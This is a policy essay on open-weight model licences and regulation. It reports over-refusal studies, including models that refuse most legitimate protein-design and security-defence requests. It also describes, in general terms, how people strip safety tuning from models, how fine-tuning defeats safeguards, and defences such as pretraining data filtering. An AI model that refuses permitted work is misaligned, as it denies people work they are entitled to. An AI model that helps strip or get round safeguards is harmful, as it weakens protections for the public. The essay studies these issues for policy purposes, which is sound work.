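Contract terms are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, since the developer can cut off a customer who breaks them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) traces such terms to best practices from 2022, in which OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs urged developers to publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm, such as spam and fraud.

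Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred businesses that built on its models from trying to bypass the built-in safety features. A business could lower the adjustable safety settings only if its use case called for that, and Google might then review the app before approving it. The terms also prohibited offering apps aimed at under-18s and using the service to develop a competing model. A later version keeps the ban on competing models and the duty to follow a prohibited use policy, and limits the API to professional or business purposes.

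Google's terms use a different method from OpenRAIL's. The 2024 version made the customer responsible for how others used the generated content it shared with them. A business that is liable for its users has a reason to write rules for them, even if Google doesn't supply the wording. This suits API wrappers well, because their operators know their users better than Google does.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both required business customers to follow a usage policy. Anthropic also prohibited resale of its service without its approval, and OpenAI prohibited customers from selling or transferring API keys, the passwords that identify an account. These two prohibitions help each developer know whose requests it is answering.

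Approved resellers pass the terms along, sometimes by doing little more than linking to them. Databricks, a data company that offers other developers' models to its customers, publishes a table that links to Anthropic's usage policy beside a Claude model and to Meta's licence and policy beside each Llama model. It describes the links as a convenience and makes customers responsible for complying. Private deals are harder to assess because, as Stanford CRFM noted, outsiders can't tell how partnership agreements between companies alter the published policies.

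### The argument for standard clauses

Developers who write their own licence terms make compliance harder for people downstream. If a fine-tuner combines two models with different lists of restrictions, the result must respect every restriction on both lists. Each added model can lengthen the combined list but never shorten it. Some combinations cannot be lawfully licensed, because a software licence such as the GPL may rule out the extra restrictions that OpenRAIL requires. If both developers had used the same standard list, that list would apply to the combined model, and the fine-tuner would not need a lawyer to work out the restrictions.

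McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from the leading licences and sorted them into 22 kinds. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only two covered malware. One of the developers they interviewed avoided modifying a licence because users struggle to tell licences apart. Another had neither the expertise nor the money to write a licence.

One proposal is a licence generator similar to the one Creative Commons offers artists and writers. Every licence would contain a fixed core of restrictions, and the developer would tick boxes to add others in areas such as health or privacy. A second tool would scan a project's components and report which terms apply. The tick boxes are a sensible compromise, because a fully standard list would make no use of the developer's special knowledge of the model, which was a main reason for using a licence.

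Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, after finding examples in real Hugging Face projects of the legal risks that mismatched licences create. They propose a new family of licences, called ModelGo Licenses. These could help if large developers adopt them, but until then they add another set of terms for fine-tuners to read.

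None of the 22 kinds of clause forbids removing safety tuning, so a standard that only collected existing practice in 2024 would have omitted such a ban. NVIDIA's clause would be a better template for one, with Meta's word "intentionally" added to protect people who weaken refusals by accident.

### Lawful users and bad actors

Critics reply that restrictions deter legitimate users such as hospitals, whose lawyers read licences closely, but not fraudsters, who will ignore a licence just as they ignore criminal law. OpenRAIL-M forbids using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, even if a doctor checks the model's answers, though some other licences make an exception for this.

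Meta's Llama policy bans use in operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an imaginary electric company, which may not use Llama to manage the grid for the city of Burlington. Running a power grid is legal and useful, and Meta cannot judge whether this particular company would do it safely. Meta invites organisations with a prohibited use to contact it, and the RAIL Initiative likewise suggests contacting the licensor. That may work for a large utility with one supplier, but a small company whose model descends from three others might need three permissions, perhaps from people who no longer respond.

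The RAIL Initiative, which wrote the licences, concedes that including restrictions may not be enough to stop bad actors from misusing an openly released model. It leaves each licensor to decide whether to enforce the restrictions, but still expects the possibility of enforcement to deter some people.

Licence restrictions probably deter best when an established company is considering something legal but harmful. OpenRAIL-M forbids using a model to predict from someone's writing that they will commit a crime, and in many places no statute does. A software firm that wants to sell such a product has assets, a reputation and lawyers who will notice the clause. Restrictions on fraud or child abuse add much less, because those acts are already crimes and the people who commit them rarely consult lawyers first. A licence would therefore do more good by listing a few lawful uses that the model's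 developer has specific reasons to worry about than by listing many crimes.

### The move to Apache and MIT

In 2026 the companies behind the best-known restrictive licences largely stopped using them for new models and turned to Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences that allow any use. Both require people who pass the model on to keep the copyright and licence notices, and Apache also requires them to mark changed files. Neither requires them to preserve safeguards, so someone can remove the refusals from an Apache-licensed model and publish the result without breaching the licence.

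Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on Google's open-source blog, promised developers that they could build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", a fair description of its earlier Gemma terms. A separate launch post, also titled *Gemma 4*, attributed the change to feedback from developers. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

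On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) released a new Open Model Agreement without the guardrail clause, the clearest ban on removing safeguards in any of these licences. The new agreement lists no forbidden uses, and the licence is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright.

Meta followed on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run locally. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) celebrated it as open source under Apache 2.0. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta also promised to open its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Llama remains under the old terms, which Meta still defends on its website as a balance between open access and protection against misuse.

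Competition explains much of the move away from restrictive licences. The software developer Simon Willison, who tracks what he calls "janky" licences on his blog (Willison 2026), wrote in April 2025 that Llama's terms were becoming a liability for Meta now that it had real rivals. By July he judged that the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories. That month, Alibaba's Qwen models used the Apache 2.0 licence, and those of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, used MIT. DeepSeek had switched to MIT in January 2025 with its R1 model, after licensing earlier models with use restrictions much like OpenRAIL's. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, with a minimal usage policy that asks people to obey the law. A company that attaches a long list of prohibitions now has to persuade customers to accept them when a comparable model has none. A single developer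 can't easily keep its restrictions under that pressure, which is an argument for a shared standard or a statute.

Hugging Face figures show the same trend, although the counts aren't fully comparable. McDuff and colleagues found that RAIL licences grew from 1% of licensed models in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, second only to Apache at 38% and ahead of MIT at 17.5%. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, so its share of actual use was smaller. *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a May 2026 count by the analyst firm RedMonk, covered about 2.9 million models. Apache was still first, with about two and a half times as many models as MIT, and OpenRAIL had fallen to third. More than two thirds of licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software and whose approved licences don't restrict uses.

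The largest group in RedMonk's count, almost 70% of models, has no licence. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reported nearly 60% in a different sample. If about 30% of models have a licence and less than a third of those licences are unapproved, at most about one model in ten displays terms that could restrict harmful use. The true share is lower, because the unapproved group also includes licences that deal only with money or attribution. More models may be legally subject to restrictions, since a fine-tuned Llama remains under Meta's terms even if its page lists no licence, and RedMonk warns that some models trained with Llama wrongly display an Apache licence. But someone who downloads one of those models is not told about the restrictions.

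Developers still use custom licence terms where they have revenue to protect. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Under the licence, quoted by Willison, a company that sells access to AI models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold. Seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Resellers are large, visible and few, so Moonshot can find them and negotiate. A developer that wanted resellers to keep a model's refusals in place could include that condition in the same agreement.

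## The case for leaving people free to remove safeguards

Companies that moved to Apache 2.0 now let anyone remove a model's refusals, mainly because customers prefer simple terms. Some people think this freedom is right in itself and would defend it even if restrictive licences sold well. Their argument about models concerns who controls software. There is a separate argument about content, based on the safety of people whose pictures carry data about them, and a journalist who deletes the location from a photograph for that reason may have no opinion on uncensored models.

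### Software freedom and use restrictions

The argument about models comes from the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in the 1980s. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users must have: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The movement considers a licence unethical if it withholds any of these freedoms.

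A passage in the free software definition, written about ordinary programs, closely fits model refusals. A program that arbitrarily rejects some of its users' input can still be free, because users can remove the code that does this and share the result. By the same reasoning, a developer may tune a model to refuse anything, provided nobody stops recipients from undoing it. The definition also rules out a licence that permits only changes somebody else considers improvements. NVIDIA's old clause fails that test because it let users remove a guardrail only if they substituted a similar one.

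Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, also gives practical reasons against licences that restrict use. People disagree about ethics. He supports medical experiments on animals, for example, while an animal rights group once proposed a licence that would forbid them. If every developer wrote such convictions into a licence, anyone using a system with hundreds of components would have to check every licence before each task. A licence also wouldn't stop a government from committing torture, since the developer would have to enforce it through that government's courts. Even if such restrictions worked, he thinks developers shouldn't have the power to impose them, which he compares to selling a pen with conditions on what the buyer may write.

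In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman also founded, applied this reasoning to Responsible AI Licenses and called them nonfree and unethical. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation objected that the licences restrict users without requiring developers to release the training data, settings and source code that users need to control a model. This is a fair criticism of the name "responsible", because a model can carry all 13 OpenRAIL restrictions while its developer discloses almost nothing about how it was made.

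The open-source rule has a more commercial origin. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids licences that exclude a field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research, and says the main aim was to keep out terms that prevented commercial use. That gives little direct support for removing safety tuning. The organisation's later definition of open-source AI goes much further by requiring that people be free to modify a system for any purpose, "including to change its output", and to share the modified version.

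Some free software developers disagree. mjg59 (2019), a blogger in the movement, pointed out that free software licences stop your neighbour from denying other people the code, but don't stop your neighbour from using it for mass surveillance. The ethical source movement, described in The Turing Way's *Ethical Source*, would give up the freedom to run software for any purpose to protect other rights. Few projects have adopted its licences, and vagueness is one difficulty. mjg59 notes that a well-known licence requiring use "for Good, not Evil" never defined either word.

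These principles all govern what a *licence* may contain, and the people who hold them accept that the law still applies. Stallman writes that fraud with a free program is still fraud. The GNU Project tells developers not to write export controls into their licences, but accepts that developers can't override those controls. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* treats responsible AI development, including government regulation, as "a separate conversation". Slashdot's *FSF* reported that in January 2025 the foundation complained that Meta's Llama 3.1 licence gave the company powers that only elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking.

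That last complaint applies only to licences, so the argument from software freedom is much stronger against restrictive licences than against a statutory duty. If a legislature required fine-tuners to preserve refusals, the foundation would need another objection, probably that the law stopped people from controlling their own computers.

### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford makes the ownership argument more bluntly. He founded Cognitive Computations, a group that modifies models and lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), he explained how he had removed the refusals from several open chatbots. Their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, so the chatbots had learned its refusals too. Hartford deleted the refusals and the answers he considered biased from the training data, then retrained the underlying model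 on the rest.

His example of a refusal involves a word puzzle. The user asks the assistant to imagine being a spy and to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The assistant declines to help with espionage.

Hartford argues that ChatGPT has the values of American popular culture, with a liberal slant, and that Muslims, Christians, Republicans and Democrats each deserve their own model. This is a good argument for letting people choose their safeguards, but a weaker one for having none. Hartford partly agrees, since he wants people to start from a model without refusals and add the values they choose. A reader commented under his essay that Hartford couldn't identify "biased" answers without relying on a bias of his own. That seems right, since deciding which opinions to delete takes judgment, even if deleting refusals is fairly mechanical.

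He also defends uses that refusals block, such as novels with murderous characters, erotic role-play and plain curiosity about how bombs work. Some researchers also need models without safeguards. Studying what safety tuning changes inside a model requires a version without it for comparison, and testing an external filter requires a model that will produce the text the filter is supposed to catch. Developers could meet some of these needs by giving approved researchers access, although a small university group may struggle to get approval.

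Hartford concedes that it is good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. He also tells people who download his models that they are responsible for what they do with the output, as they would be with a knife.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

How much refusals hinder legitimate users is partly an empirical question. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*, and the rates they measure depend heavily on which requests they test.

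Refusals are uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of those refusals may have been justified. At 2.3%, someone who asks 20 questions a day would be refused roughly every other day.

People in certain jobs have legitimate requests refused much more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students explained that they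 were authorised, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the explanation from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the difficulty of the tasks can't account for most of the gap. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect when small models that run on an organisation's own computers handle criminal-law work.

Refusals disrupt automated work more, because software can't always rephrase a request the way a student can. If an agent needs answers to ten requests in a row, and each independently has a 12.2% chance of refusal, it will get through all ten only 27% of the time.

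In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, which drug researchers use. They wrote requests in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. A separate set of 15 requests asked for something plainly harmful. Seven of the models show the range of results.

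| Model | Refused requests about harmless human proteins | Refused plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A researcher whose model refuses nine out of ten ordinary requests has good reason to complain. But Grok refused every harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones, so safety doesn't require over-refusal on this scale. The problem looks more like poor tuning, which the researcher could avoid by changing models. Tuning can also get worse between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, and its successor refused more than twice that share. Both versions refused everything in the most dangerous category, so the extra refusals brought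 no improvement there.

Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful prompts generally also refuse more harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful answers. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 kept both rates below 1%. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.84) between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. Newer Qwen models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since Al Hasan and Biswas gave models credit for answering hostile prompts harmlessly.

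Both papers give Hartford's cultural argument some support. In *SSP-Bench*, models most often wrongly refused questions about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and seldom wrongly refused questions about illegal activities (3.3%). Al Hasan and Biswas quote a person who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

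Some of the highest refusal figures don't apply to open-weight models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separated refusals that Claude Opus 5 wrote itself from those imposed by a filter on Anthropic's servers. On one set of difficult but harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Users can't remove that filter by fine-tuning, and it isn't included when they download an open-weight model. In the security competition, the open-weight model refused least, at 6.6%, so the defenders who were free to remove its refusals had the least need to do so.

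Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can use models without refusals, so the burden of refusals falls on defenders. This is a serious point, but the imbalance exists partly because people publish uncensored models, so it can't by itself justify publishing more of them. It does count against a law that would bind defenders in one country while attackers download uncensored models from another.

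### Changing a copy and publishing it

Hartford argues that a model on his computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster, car, knife and lighter do. The comparison works for a model he keeps at home, but it doesn't cover uploading one for strangers to use on their computers. American safety rules require makers and importers of disposable lighters to make them hard for small children to use, but an owner can still remove the child guard. People can consistently accept both the rule and the owner's freedom to remove the guard.

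The GNU Project treats changing a program and distributing the changed version as separate freedoms. It defends the second on the separate ground that the whole community can benefit from one person's work. The Open Source Initiative similarly argues that software improves faster when people can share their experiments. Both arguments rest on the public good, so harm to the public can outweigh them more easily than it can outweigh someone's claim to control their own machine.

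The best reply is that a right to remove safeguards only for private use would be useless to most people. To remove the refusals from one model, Hartford rented a machine with four high-end processors, edited the training code and ran it for about a day. A novelist who wants help with a murder scene is unlikely to do that. If people could have an uncensored model only by making it themselves, the freedom would be limited to those with programming skills, although the movement has always claimed to defend users in general.

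That reply shows that *some* sharing matters, but not that everyone must be able to download every modified model. A law could let a hospital share its version with other hospitals, or let Hartford publish his instructions while restricting the finished weights. Free software advocates would reject both compromises because their definition requires freedom to distribute to "anyone anywhere", but someone who starts from Hartford's toaster argument could accept them. How much the compromises would achieve depends on who downloads uncensored models and why.

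Honest naming is less disputed. The GNU Project accepts licences that require people to rename a modified version and identify the changes as theirs, as long as this isn't too burdensome. The Open Source Initiative permits a renaming rule because users have a right to know who is responsible for their software. A requirement to write "refusals removed" on a model's page would fit the spirit of both. A requirement to notify the original developer would conflict with the GNU Project's position that people who publish changes shouldn't have to inform anyone in particular, and that people who keep their changes private needn't mention them at all.

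### What provenance data reveals about people

The case for letting people remove credentials from content starts with privacy. Besides the fact that AI was involved, a credential can include the place and time of a photograph, the device, and sometimes the photographer's name. The World Privacy Forum cites a specialist who tested C2PA on an election observation mission and warned that metadata can identify a particular phone and its owner, which could expose the owner to persecution.

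In its assessment of potential harms, C2PA warns that a government could issue signing certificates to all its citizens, require journalists to attach their identities to what they publish online, and use the certificates to find and punish those journalists. It also warns that companies could build tools that comply with the standard and still sell users' information.

The standard asks toolmakers to let people choose whether to include personal details, and it allows redaction afterwards. Suppose a witness photographs police beating a protester, and a single assertion in the credential records both the location and the camera model. Redaction works like this:

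1. The software removes that assertion.
2. It can add a new assertion that contains only the camera model.
3. It records that a redaction took place. If the old assertion's label remains, readers can also see what type of information is missing.
4. It signs an updated manifest.

The software may not redact the actions assertion, because C2PA considers the history of edits essential to understanding the file.

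Redaction only partly protects the witness. The redacted details may survive elsewhere, such as in an earlier copy, and C2PA can't force toolmakers to offer redaction. A frightened person may find it simpler and safer to delete the whole credential. California's Act leaves individuals free to do that, but a duty on everyone who passes content on would forbid it.

Duties on platforms can also hurt people who didn't know what their file contained. California's committee staff suggested a narrower duty to keep only data about the device or system. This is sensible for AI images but still risky for photographs, because data about the device may identify a witness who took the picture.

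Deleting a credential has a drawback if viewers learn to distrust files without one. The World Privacy Forum reports concern that this distrust would penalise the people who made the files. It also mentions a camera maker that planned to offer credentials only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade licence. A freelance photographer might then look less trustworthy than a newspaper because they couldn't buy the licence. Some supporters of the standard hope viewers will treat a missing credential as a warning, but the more viewers do so, the less voluntary credentials become.

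### Hiding a name without hiding the use of AI

None of this shows that people need a right to hide the fact that AI made a picture. A C2PA credential records that fact in the actions assertion, which nobody may redact, and records names and locations in other assertions. So the standard already allows people to protect their identity while disclosing the use of AI.

Real watermarks often disclose more than the use of AI. California's, for example, must include a unique identifier. If the developer keeps records that link the identifier to an account, the police could demand the name of whoever made a satirical picture of a president. This is a strong objection to California's mark, but a watermark that disclosed only the use of AI would answer it, because viewers would still get the main fact and the police would learn very little about who made the picture.

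The case is harder when a human rights group uses AI to replace a witness's face in genuine footage. A label may lead viewers to dismiss the testimony as fake, and a government accused of abuses would encourage them to. Removing the label would protect the group's credibility but mislead viewers about what the camera recorded. A label that explains which part changed and why seems better, if platforms will display that much detail. WITNESS proposed that updated marks link to the original, but here a link to the unaltered footage would expose the witness.

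The privacy argument does not justify forging marks. The specification for adding identities to C2PA credentials warns that an attacker might copy somebody's identity from one file to another, making that person appear responsible for a controversial or illegal picture. A dissident has as much to fear from that as from a leaked location. A law could therefore allow redaction and still ban false marks, but it would have to define "false" carefully. A newspaper that replaces a photographer's credential with its own changes who vouches for the picture, and that should remain legal as long as the new statements are true.

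## The case for placing the duty on developers and model hosts

A regulator who wanted to stop people from removing a model's refusals would first have to find those people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Supporters of a narrower duty would leave most of these models' makers alone and put the obligation on the company that trains the original model and the few large sites that distribute model files, because both are easy to find and can afford to do the work.

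*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the argument for starting with the original developer. People who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the world, and are growing in number. A single rule would suit few of them and burden the smallest most. They may also know too little about the underlying model to judge how their changes affected it. The original developer knows more, has more money, and makes its decisions before anyone else has a copy.

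Williams and her co-authors recommend voluntary guidance for modifiers now, and targeted duties later for any who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also see two problems with relying on developers. No developer can foresee every modification, and a developer held responsible for other people's changes may stop allowing changes at all.

A duty on developers can replace a duty on fine-tuners only if developers can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and ordinary safety tuning does not survive it.

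### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the information. Safety tuning changes whether the model outputs it, so someone who removes the refusals gains access to it. Developers have tried to make the tuning harder to undo, but according to Casper and colleagues, other researchers later defeated several of these defences.

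With filtering, the developer deletes documents on the dangerous subject before the main training run, known as pretraining. The model never learns the material, so removing its refusals does not reveal it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built the filter in stages:

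1. A language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents related to biological threats.
2. Software searched every training document for those keywords and kept about 92% of them without further checks.
3. In the strictest version, the software discarded all the rest, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents.
4. In a milder version, a small classifier reread the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. That cut the share removed from this stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

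The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing as the training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained one of them on the unfiltered data for comparison.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

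The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences had. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't teach them the material either, although it quickly disabled a leading defence that developers add after pretraining. Because a filtered model never had the knowledge, the fine-tuner with the repair manuals can't accidentally restore it.

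### How far the result reaches

Filtering removes knowledge from a model but doesn't control its behaviour. If someone pastes a scientific paper into the prompt, a filtered model can use it to answer questions almost as well as an unfiltered one. In experiments, a second defence helped with this, but no combination tested withstood every attack.

Filtering also seems to do little to prevent harms that don't depend on specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier work on models trained without toxic text, and found that those models weren't consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to insult people or comply with a harmful request can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering could keep knowledge of biological weapons out of an uncensored model but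 couldn't stop it from writing harassment.

The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is also not much of an obstacle in absolute terms. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The exam and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

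The models were also small and had no chatbot training. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, and say that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why some work and others fail.

A law requiring developers to make safeguards permanent would demand something nobody knows how to do, but a duty to filter out a few well-defined subjects and show that the filter worked looks achievable.

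### What developers could do before release

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Besides filtering, they want better ways to make trained models resist tampering, tests of how models behave after tampering, methods for releasing models in stages, and tools for tracking copies.

Testing is the most obvious candidate for a legal duty. Safety tests are usually run on the model as released, with its refusals intact, but the public will soon have versions without them. A developer can find out what those versions would do by removing the refusals itself before release. If the altered model gives dangerous help, the developer can still withhold the weights, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them.

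In a staged release, a developer might first offer a model through its API, watch how people misuse it for a few months, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. This delays outside researchers and small companies, but only for a while.

Few developers report doing any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six sets mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of deliberate tampering, and no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tools for tracing copies. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, but Casper and colleagues think companies have limited incentives to invest in these safeguards, which is a reason to require at least the tampering tests by law.

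### Europe's one-third rule for modifiers

The EU's AI Act already puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, the organisation that places the model on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a rule of thumb that modifiers become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

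The guidelines measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. For many large language models, they approximate the total as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, which is plenty to change how it responds to requests. That takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

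The threshold depends on how much computing the original model took. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the guidelines supply a fallback figure. The fallback is higher for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models.

| Case | Threshold in operations | How many times larger than the hobbyist's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | About 2 million |
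| Unknown, ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | About 70,000 |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 7 million |

*P* is normally the same before and after, so it cancels out. A fine-tuner who retrains the whole model therefore exceeds the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission's examples include small models trained on 36 trillion tokens, and modifying one of those would take more than 12 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* was about 600 times too small to reach the one-third threshold.

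Someone who removes a model's safety tuning therefore does not normally become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and presents this as a benefit because most people can build on existing models without taking on a provider's paperwork.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much the modifier has added to its abilities, but a poor guide to what they have taken away, because a very small change can remove the model's refusals. Under the guidelines, the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals from an extremely capable model changes its systemic risk, however little computing that took. The guidelines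 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even if the hobbyist counted as a provider, the model's refusals would gain little protection. An ordinary provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and a free and open-source release is exempt from the documentation duties. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

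The Commission's reasoning about modified models supports a duty on the original developer. The Commission explains that a modifier who passes the one-third mark should take over the duties for systemic risk because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen such a large change. This suggests that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including a cheap fine-tune that removes refusals. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, so it could now ask the developer of a very powerful open-weight model what it did about the possibility of such fine-tuning.

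### A developer's duty already in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Examples in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, refusal training, and filters on requests and outputs. This places a duty to *have* safeguards on the company best placed to install them.

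The preamble is less clear about people who remove those safeguards. It says providers should account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". That phrase presumably covers clever prompting, but it might not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, even though fine-tuning can be quick and cheap. If a court treats fine-tuning as a significant modification, a developer could release an open-weight image model whose refusals can be removed within days and still comply. The preamble also says that a provider's response to reported misuse should be reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. This is fair to developers who can't recall their weights, but it sets the lowest standard for the models that are hardest to control.

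The ban does apply directly to some modifiers. Anyone who adapts a general image model to undress people and offers the result as an app in the EU has put a system on the market for a prohibited purpose. The one-third rule, which concerns who provides a *model*, is no defence because the ban covers systems. Using any system for that purpose is also illegal. So the EU relies on the developer for prevention but still pursues the worst modifiers, much as Williams and her co-authors recommend.

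### What model hosts allow

Developers can't do much about a modified copy that a stranger uploads, but the site hosting it can. The AI Act doesn't give hosts a provider's duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as the provider, not the repository. California's rule for hosts covers only provenance marks. Whether models without refusals are available therefore depends largely on what each site permits.

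The content Hugging Face bans includes sexual material involving minors and sexual content that the person shown didn't agree to. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in its entry *Hugging Face Content Policy* that uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse if their files could help someone generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

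None of those prohibitions mentions removing a model's refusals, and the site openly hosts models altered in this way. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the site listed more than 6,000 models made with one popular removal technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The page for *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, whose maker calls it an uncensored version of an Alibaba model, requires visitors to log in and review conditions before they can download it. The maker warns that the model has no default safety guarantees and disclaims responsibility for the consequences. The same page directs users to a copy on Ollama, which lets people run models on their own computers. Both hosts distribute the model under a name that indicates its refusals were removed.

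In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that pressure from payment processors led to the ban, and that users had made many pornographic images with such models. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models before they disappeared, and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

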